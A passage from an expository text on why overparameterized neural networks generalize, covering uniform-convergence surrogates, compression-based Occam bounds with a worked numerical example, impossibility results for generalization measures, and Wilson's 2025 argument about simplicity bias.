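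Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied differently in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020). They compare the learned predictor with a simpler substitute from a class with uniform convergence, and separately bound the difference between the two. In the linear example, keeping the signal weight and setting all the noise weights to zero gives a substitute that makes no errors. The original classifier differs from it on about one new point in 25,000.

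Another approach gives up a common margin for the whole class. Before seeing the data, choose a code for networks in which no description is the beginning of another, and allow a network with a $k$-bit description a failure probability of $\delta2^{-k}$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network's true error exceeds its training error by at most

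$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.12 for a network compressible to 2,000 bits. Fitting random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the bound exceed 1. The same architecture can therefore have a useful guarantee on real labels but none on random ones, the distinction that Zhang and colleagues had found missing. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues used compression to obtain guarantees for language models that are better than random guessing.

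Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum and colleagues showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that when a model has far more capacity than data, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned predictor is close to the true error for all algorithms and distributions. An accurate bound must therefore rely on assumptions about the data or the training method.

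Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that compression bounds and related older tools already explain perfect fits to noise and the success of very large models. On this view, a flexible class is harmless if the learner is biased toward its simple members. This seems to answer the random-label experiment, but a compression bound takes the trained network as given, so it does not explain why training on real data finds a network that compresses well.
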